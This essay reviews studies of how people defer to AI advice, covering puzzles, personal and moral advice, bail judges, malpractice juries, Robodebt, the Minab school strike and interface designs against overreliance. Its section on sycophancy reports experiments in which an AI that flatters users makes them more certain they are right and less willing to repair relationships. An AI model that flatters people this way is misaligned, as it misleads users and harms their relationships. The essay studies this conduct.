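*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

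In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles of this kind. A third worked alone, and the others could chat with an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong.

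Participants opened the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

The assistant did not cause all of the errors that people adopted from it. It gave the wrong answers that people tend to give anyway, and those working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better guide to the harm. If the whole fall came from puzzles where people opened the assistant, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points. So roughly a quarter of the time, somebody who looked at a wrong answer lost a puzzle they would otherwise have got right. (This assumes that people were no more likely to open the assistant on puzzles they couldn't solve.)

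People with the assistant scored about 51% on average across its right and wrong answers, slightly better than those working alone. It is unclear how many of them surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense, because the experiment recorded their answers but not how carefully they thought. Someone could check the arithmetic and still make the same mistake as the assistant.

A time limit made errors more common. In the second experiment, people who used the assistant at least twice got 20% of the puzzles it answered wrongly right without a time limit, and 12% when they had 30 seconds per puzzle. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its errors, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

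Shaw and Nave did not record whether people would rather have given no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI model got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

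In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Putting money at stake made people slightly more willing to decline to answer. When they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those without the AI declined 41% of the time and those with it 8%. People with the AI answered about three-quarters of the questions wrongly, so they lost roughly 6 cents a question, though they would have lost nothing by declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. With no money at stake, people who saw it declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw no advice.

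Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI here cannot have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found AI right on most factual questions has a good reason to prefer its answer to giving none, and the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Several newer models they tried often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. The experiments are good evidence of what people do when an AI is confidently wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens.

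### Personal advice

Personal advice has no answer key, so in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they had acted on it. Their trial, run largely by the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 participants. Most spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group.

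People did not seem to be more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an automated rating classed as high-stakes, and 62% said they had followed advice on the problems they had described as most severe. Giving the AI participants' personal details slightly raised the rate of following advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The control group's figure shows how easily people will say they have followed advice. Someone who mentions an interest in gardening, is advised to plant herbs and later plants some can truthfully say they followed the advice. The trial also had no group that discussed the same problems without getting advice, so it can't show how many people would have done the same things anyway. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the AI wasn't only recommending what they already planned.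 But they reported their own behavior to the researchers who had provided the advice, and may have wanted to please them.

### Moral advice

In an experiment on moral advice published in 2023, Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Of the participants who had received advice from ChatGPT in favour of sacrificing one person to save five, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who had received advice against it.

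Their later experiment, with 1,269 people, tested whether ChatGPT's arguments produced this effect. Some participants saw its advice with the argument, and others saw only the advice.

| What participants saw | Advice in favour: share who would push | Advice against: share who would push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's advice with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT's advice without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
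| A "moral advisor" with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| A "moral advisor" without an argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

At least four in ten participants would have given whichever answer ChatGPT recommended, unless the advice pushed some people toward the opposite answer. The advice was no less influential when it came without an argument. Krügel and colleagues conclude that moral dilemmas are uncomfortable and that advice offers a "cheap way to escape" them. This explanation is plausible and resembles Steffel and Williams's finding that people delegate choices they expect to regret. But the bridge dilemma was imaginary, and participants with no firm view may have followed the recommendation simply because their answer had no consequences.

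Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more familiar dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 for it online. In an experiment, 663 people gave their view of a dilemma, talked to an AI about other problems, read its advice to take the selfish option, and then gave their view again on a 100-point scale.

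The advice came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and across those two groups people moved about 8 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from it.

Landes and colleagues think that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. Their evidence is that a recommendation without reasons worked as well as one with reasons. But the recommendation alone may have made people think of the reason for selling the laptop online, since the extra $100 is an obvious one. The advice also changed few minds completely, since the average answer was still on the generous side afterwards.

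### Advice that agrees with the user

When an assistant agrees with its user, there is no gap between their views from which to calculate the weight of advice, but the agreement can still affect what the user does next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise try to repair the relationship.

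In a related experiment, 801 people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply about it. Their reactions did not clearly depend on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Flattering replies had more effect on people who regarded the source as objective. This fits Boyer's view that people find an answer more believable when nobody's interests seem to have shaped it, although the flattering replies favoured the reader.

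The less flattering reply in that experiment told participants they were in the wrong, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not lead participants to blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side.

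In their three-week trial with 1,364 people, participants who talked to a sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who talked to a neutral or a challenging one. The trial did not establish what people went on to do. When 500 other people tried all three kinds, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI as the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

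Given that preference, people who can choose between assistants may end up with one that recommends what they already wanted to do. Following its advice could then look like deference, even though the advice would have changed very little except their confidence.

### After the AI makes a mistake

Psychologists studied these questions long before chatbots. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about "automation bias", the tendency to rely on an automated system's cues instead of checking carefully. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", finding that people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's on structured tasks.

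These findings are compatible, since people can prefer algorithms until they see one fail. Later studies often found neither aversion to algorithms nor appreciation of them. According to Krügel and colleagues, recent evidence suggests that people use advice from machines about as much as advice from humans. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the same advice swayed them equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT.

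A strong aversion to errors should make people stop following an AI that has just given them terrible advice. Landes and colleagues tested this with 490 people. Some participants first received useful answers from an AI called AdviceAI, while others received nonsense. For example, its advice for a person whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project was to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. All participants then read sensible-looking advice about the laptop or a similar dilemma.

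The absurd answers did not make AdviceAI's later advice less influential. People's answers differed by about 24 points between selfish and generous advice when AdviceAI had been useful before, and by about 29 points when it had been absurd. Given the margin of error, the absurd answers could have reduced the effect by at most about 5 points. Participants did notice the poor quality, rating it at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50 after two absurd answers, but the average rating returned to about zero after the sensible one.

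In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were not simply rejecting more of everything it said. Since the same people received both money and feedback, we don't know which made the difference.

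One explanation for the different results is that absurd advice is easy to recognize, so people may feel they can judge each answer separately. A plausible wrong answer to a puzzle is harder to recognize, and people have to learn from feedback that they need to check. That would be a problem for personal advice, where the errors are usually plausible and feedback may never come.

People outside the laboratory can also stop asking, as some DeepSeek users did when its fortune-telling contradicted itself. Landes and colleagues could not observe this because they showed everyone the final piece of advice. Someone might abandon an assistant after one ridiculous answer, or might keep using it and follow whatever looks sensible.

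### When overruling the AI helps

Following an AI is usually the better choice when the AI is right much more often than the user. Suppose an AI would correctly diagnose 80 of 100 difficult cases, and a physician working alone would correctly diagnose 40. If the physician replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own on a randomly chosen case, the chance of being right would halve.

On yes-or-no questions, overruling the AI can still help if a person is right more than half the times they do it. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90 of 100 questions and the user on 70, with independent mistakes. They disagree on 34 questions, and the user is right on only seven of those. If the user overrules the AI on the eight disagreements where they feel surest and is right on six, they score 94 instead of the 90 they would get by always following the AI. If they are right on only three, they score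 88.

Shaw and Nave's results suggest that this is difficult. In their first experiment, people rejected 20% of the AI's wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. With pay and feedback, people rejected 42% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. The table applies these rates to 100 yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

| Questions the AI gets right | Score if the user always follows | Score with the first experiment's rejection rates | Score with the rates under pay and feedback |
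|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 56 | 67 |
| 70 | 70 | 71 | 77 |
| 90 | 90 | 85 | 87 |

People gain a lot by rejecting some answers from an AI that is right half the time. The same habits leave them worse off than following the AI blindly when it is right 90% of the time, because they reject too many right answers. People would probably reject fewer answers from a better AI, so the real loss might be smaller. Still, advice to "always question the AI" could lower accuracy when the AI is good and the user has no special knowledge.

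### Questions about one's own values

This reasoning depends on a record of right and wrong answers, and no such record exists for questions such as whether to leave a job. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues add that the answer depends on the person's values and on circumstances that keep changing. The person may need to rethink the question repeatedly rather than settle it with one verdict.

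On some moral questions, an AI's inconsistency has ruled out a good record. In late 2022, ChatGPT sometimes advised in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against, in reply to questions that differed only in wording. If one of those answers is correct, a source that gives each of them half the time is right half the time. (Krügel and colleagues note that later versions recognized the dilemma and declined to take a side.)

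Some objections would remain even if the advice were consistent. Landes and colleagues review the reasons philosophers have given for distrusting moral deference. It can limit people's moral growth, prevent them from contributing their own views to their community, and leave them with convictions that are not authentically theirs. These objections would apply even if the AI were always right, as would Baril's doubt about deferring to authorities.

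Personal decisions also involve questions of fact, and an AI's track record matters for those. Suppose a new job would pay £6,000 more but take up two more evenings a week. An AI might be much better than I am at estimating the pay, the hours and the chance that the employer will go bankrupt. But it can't look up how much an evening at home should count against the money, because that partly depends on what I decide to care about.

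Predictions about one's own happiness are harder to classify. Levitt's coin-toss experiment gives some reason to doubt that people are the best judges of what will make them happy, since those told to make an important change ended up happier. These people were already stuck, and a source that always recommended change might have guided them better than their own hesitation. An AI with data on how similar decisions had turned out for thousands of others could, in principle, do better still.

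The British trial found no sign that GPT-4o had this advantage. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, when three-quarters of them said they had followed the AI's advice, the groups did not differ in well-being.

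## What happens when professionals and officials can point to an AI recommendation?

Professionals and officials can have a reason to follow an AI recommendation they don't believe. A judge, a doctor or a police chief may have to explain a decision to voters, a jury or a parliamentary committee, while someone who takes an assistant's advice about their own job answers mostly to themselves. If those judging the decision are harsher on someone who overrode a correct recommendation than on someone who followed a wrong one, following is safer for the decision-maker, even when it is worse for everyone else.

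### The blame calculation

Suppose an AI system recommends one of an official's two options, and the official believes the recommendation has probability *p* of being right. The official receives blame *F* for following a wrong recommendation, blame *O* for overriding a right one, and no blame if the choice turns out well.

expected blame for following = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected blame for overriding = *p* × *O*

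An official can expect less blame for following a recommendation than for overriding it when *p*, the chance that it is right, is greater than *F*/(*F* + *O*), where *F* is the blame for wrongly following and *O* is the blame for wrongly overriding. If both mistakes attract equal blame, an official who wants to minimize blame follows only recommendations that are more likely right than wrong. If a wrong override attracts four times as much blame (*F* = 1, *O* = 4), the threshold falls to 20%. An official who thinks a recommendation has a 30% chance of being right then expects 0.7 units of blame for following it and 1.2 for overriding it. If that estimate is accurate, following the recommendation in 100 such cases will produce 70 mistakes, compared with 30 from overriding it.

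Most officials also care about getting the answer right. If an official also feels 10 units of guilt for a mistake of either kind, the threshold rises to (1 + 10)/(1 + 4 + 20), or 44%. Blame therefore matters most for people who care little about the outcome and in close cases.

The same calculation can lead people to ignore good advice. Where consulting an AI looks lazy, *F* might be 4 and *O* only 1. The threshold is then 80%, and the official will overrule a system they believe is right 75% of the time.

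*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a fuller model of a similar idea. In it, a decision-maker, such as a judge or doctor, faces an extra personal penalty for an error made against a recommendation, and so responds to recommendations too strongly. To test whether real people behave this way, we need a case in which the blame changed but the information did not.

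### Bail judges in Kentucky

A change to Kentucky's bail law in June 2011 is close to such a case. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. The decision is usually made within minutes and over the phone. Court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 by adding up points on a checklist for things like missed court dates, without machine learning. They could tell the judge whether the risk of rearrest or of failing to appear was low, moderate or high. The new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring did not change, and a judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

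*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to compare two theories. If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, judges who already knew the risk level should have made the same decisions as before. If it also protects them when a release goes wrong, they should have become more lenient.

Judges became much more lenient. In data on about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law made it a compulsory part of the call, so Albright estimated how often they had used it (in about 80% of cases) and adjusted for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation itself was estimated to increase lenient decisions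 by 30% to 40% in cases near the high-risk cut-off. Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

In Albright's explanation, the public can see that a judge was wrong when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Suppose a judge rates the downside of jailing someone as 1 and the damage to the judge from a released defendant's crime as 10. The judge will release anyone whose chance of offending is below 10%. If being able to say that the law recommended release halves that damage, the cut-off rises to 20%.

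The study measured decisions, so the role of blame is an inference. Judges might have complied because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or because agreeing took less effort than giving a reason. Another abstract of Albright's study refers more cautiously to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". The judges' excuse also came from legislators rather than a machine. The checklist ranked the defendants, but legislators chose a cut-off that covered 90% of them, although judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases.

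Elections test the effect of scrutiny more directly. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, just before competitive partisan elections, judges who were running became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote. The algorithm presumably did not become more accurate during that period, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. But judges who wanted to look tough might have detained more high-risk defendants before an election even without an algorithm.

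Judges also reject many recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who received advice from a widely used risk tool followed it 70% of the time, and cites other research in which people often overrode AI. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed them. The finding on incarceration may be compatible with Albright's result, since some defendants excused from money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

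### How jurors judge doctors

Doctors have to consider what a jury might think. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had Americans read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

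In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
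|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Larger | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, presumably by mistake.)

Whichever dose the doctor gave, the AI's support raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 but by only 0.42 points among Americans in 2023. The later study worded its question differently, which may explain some of the drop, and attitudes may also have changed. Michael Bernstein, who studies how jurors judge radiologists, told Penn State that perceptions of AI and their effect on liability are changing quickly. Among German adults, the AI's support made almost no difference to the rating of a doctor who gave the larger dose.

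We can use these ratings in the blame calculation by treating the distance from 7 as blame. In 2020, a doctor who wrongly followed advice to give the standard dose received 1.23 points of blame, and one who wrongly rejected it received 3.13, so the threshold is 28%. With the 2023 American ratings it is 41%, and for advice to give the larger dose it is 48%, which leaves hardly any incentive to defer. These figures are rough, because a point on the scale may not mean the same thing at both ends, but the pressure to defer looks much weaker than in the example where *O* was four times *F*.

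Both studies gave every doctor an AI, so they can't show whether a doctor would have been safer without one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues that included this comparison. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient, compared with about 56% when the story mentioned no AI and nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleed.

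The harm to a radiologist's defence may change their decisions less than it seems, because missing a bleed was already legally risky. Suppose, for illustration, that ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan brings a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit. Without AI, a radiologist who wanted to avoid blame would then act on any suspected bleed with more than a 15% chance of being real (10/66). If an AI had flagged the bleed, that threshold would fall to 12% (10/85). The flag may also change the radiologist's mind about whether the bleed is real, which is an ordinary use of evidence.

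Jurors also responded to information about the AI and to how carefully the radiologist had worked. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. In a later experiment, reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who wrongly overruled the AI after looking at the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it. The share was 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. Professionals who can show they made an independent judgment may therefore have less need to defer to the AI.

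Radiologists might defer in this way without trusting the AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted such a tool when it conflicted with their first impression. But the survey measured only trust. We would need records of what radiologists did after a conflicting flag to know whether they followed it anyway.

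*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice and which tools hospitals adopt. Doctors' beliefs about juries may matter more than the juries themselves, since most malpractice claims settle before trial and real jurors hear from expert witnesses on both sides.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

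A person working with a machine can also receive too much blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, blaming a human operator who had little control protects the technology and the organization behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, relying partly on press releases from the plant's managers and the regulator. It later emerged that the managers had ignored problems with the filters for weeks and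 had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Elish argues that public accounts of Three Mile Island left out other people who had at least as much control as the operators. The operators' actions did make the accident worse, and Elish does not claim they were blameless. The argument is persuasive for this accident, but Elish selected cases in which operators took the blame, so the cases can't show how often this happens.

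In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The company had put a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

The safety driver's job explains why following a machine did not protect her. A doctor who accepts an AI's advice is using a tool that the hospital has approved, but a safety driver is there to catch the machine's mistakes, so *F* is very high for her. The blame calculation also assumes that a person has time to estimate *p* and choose. Someone who watches a car drive correctly for hours and then has a second or two to react cannot do this, though people may later judge them as if they could.

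### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, blame eventually reached people far above the operators. The scheme used automated data-matching and arithmetic, with no AI in the modern sense. The welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the software could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt.

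A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earn nothing and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging treats the student as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they truthfully reported no income. The agency then demands some of the benefits back, and the student has to find old payslips to prove the debt is wrong.

Ministers defended the letters as requests to explain a discrepancy. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

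Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, told the commission that he had relied on his department's advice that no new legislation was needed. The commission found that officials had warned him weeks earlier that the law would have to change. It also found that he had not asked why the warning disappeared and had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected these findings. In 2024, a separate public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct.

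When investigators asked who was responsible, the minister cited human advisers, not the software. The automation mattered more to the people who received the debts, who had trouble disputing them because often no person had made the decision. The commission established much of what ministers and officials knew, but we don't know whether any of them felt less responsible for the debts because a computer had calculated them. Officials running a manual scheme on the same bad legal advice could have made the same excuses, though they would probably have issued far fewer debts.

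### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

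Press reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. American planners believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch argues that using old data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Washington Post (2026) reported that Israel denied any role.

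The dispute is about AI's part in using that intelligence. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's AI-enabled Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Both accounts describe the campaign as a whole and do not establish what either system did in the case of the school.

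On the strike itself, the accounts differ:

- **Unnamed sources who blame people.** Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports this view. It adds that military AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab complex was a fixed site that the military had already identified.
- **Officials involved in the Pentagon's review.** They told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates the finding, since AI was one cause among several. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target.
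- **Palantir.** The company maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.
- **Anthropic.** Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.
- **David Petraeus.** The retired general, who was not speaking for the Pentagon, told a conference in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

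The Pentagon has not published its own account. Erfan notes that President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May the head of US Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, and members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would not be released until after the November elections, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

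These accounts conflict less than they seem to in the headlines. People may have left an old entry in a database, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer may have approved it after too little checking. It would still be true that "a human made the final decision", but that statement leaves out how long the human had and what they could see. Blaming the software also helps the officers who approved the strike and whoever cut the staff, while blaming individual officers helps the companies and the Pentagon's AI program.

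Investigators would need to publish Maven's records to settle what role AI played. These could show whether the system ranked the site or only displayed an existing entry, how old the imagery was, and how long the review took. Even complete records might not show whether the same officers would have approved the strike without Maven.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI check could catch outdated intelligence. It could also make an officer reluctant to approve a target the AI has rejected, or to question one it has approved.

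### Officials who used chatbots

When officials' use of general-purpose chatbots has gone wrong, they have been reluctant to cite the chatbot's authority. In late 2025, police in Birmingham, England, supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and their evidence mentioned a match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament that the error came from a Google search, then admitted in January 2026 that it came from Microsoft's Copilot. The police inspectorate found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already wanted. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days.

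Two American federal judges gave similar explanations in October 2025, after withdrawing rulings that contained serious errors. In letters to the head of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Julien Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Henry Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft.

These officials mentioned the chatbot to explain a mistake, and none argued that a decision was right because a chatbot had recommended it. The judges among them also pointed to a subordinate, as the Roman consul did with his chicken-keeper. The chatbot may be a poor excuse when nobody told them to use it, because consulting it can itself look negligent. Kentucky's judges were in a stronger position because a law required them to consider the recommendation.

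Such cases come to light only when something goes wrong, so we learn little from them about officials who cited a chatbot and had their explanation accepted. An experiment could present mock jurors with the same harmful decision, changing only whether the official chose to follow ChatGPT or followed a system their employer required them to consult. If jurors blamed the official much less when the system was required, the protection would come mainly from the employer's instruction, not from the AI.

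## Can an assistant be designed to leave the decision with the user?

Kentucky's judges received a recommendation because a law required it. When someone asks an AI assistant whether to leave a job, the company that built the assistant decides whether the reply contains a recommendation. The company can also have the assistant ask for the user's view first, express uncertainty or suggest a second opinion.

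Some of these measures make people follow wrong answers less often, though they may also make people ignore more right answers. This evidence comes mostly from puzzles and professional tasks. For personal decisions, researchers have changed what models write but have not shown that users then decide more for themselves.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for overreliance into two kinds: getting people to consider the evidence themselves, and helping them see how reliable the system is. Both suit people who want to get the answer right. But people may also overrely to avoid responsibility for a decision, and a confidence score does little to help with that.

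### Considerations without a verdict

Cheng and colleagues call an answer "oracular" if it gives the user what they asked for in an oracle-style request. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", advising them to do one is oracular, with or without evidence. Describing what PhD programmes involve or encouraging the person to think about why they want a PhD is not.

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to make models act less like oracles. The simpler method added a sentence about the user's goal to each message. Models gave fewer verdicts when the sentence began "The user wants to figure the matter out themselves", and more when it described a user who wanted a fast answer. A general instruction to think about users' long-term goals did not help.

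In another version, the model chose the goal before replying. Three commercial models chose "fast answer" 47% to 58% of the time, while four smaller open models chose it at most 8% of the time. This may be one reason the commercial models gave more verdicts. The result also suggests that letting users say which kind of help they want would be an easy remedy.

The other method was further training. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular answer to each of 6,821 messages that had received oracular ones, then trained the four open models on the pairs of answers to make the new kind more likely and the old kind less likely. This reduced verdicts about as much as stating the goal did.

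Both methods had drawbacks. The models that became least oracular also scored lowest on an automated measure of answer quality, partly because they asked more clarifying questions. In a test with 198 participants, those who simply picked the answer they preferred chose the new one 46% of the time, a mild preference for the old answers. Those who imagined wanting to develop their own interpretation chose the new one 53.1% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a clear preference.

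These results don't show that people dislike being left to decide. The trained models were small, and the training may have made their answers worse in other ways. The participants also judged replies to other people's questions, so they had no decision to make and no blame to avoid. Someone deciding whether to resign might want a verdict much more than they did, or might resent one.

Removing the verdict should reduce the assistant's influence, since Krügel and colleagues found that a recommendation swayed people as much without an argument as with one. But a reply that gives five reasons to leave and two to stay is still an implicit recommendation to leave. Cheng and colleagues measured only the answers, so we don't know whether the new ones changed people's decisions or led them to ask for fewer verdicts.

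### Answering first and slowing down

Medicine and aviation have long used procedures such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. An interface might delay the AI's recommendation, or require people to commit to their own answer before seeing it. In one-off decisions, such measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

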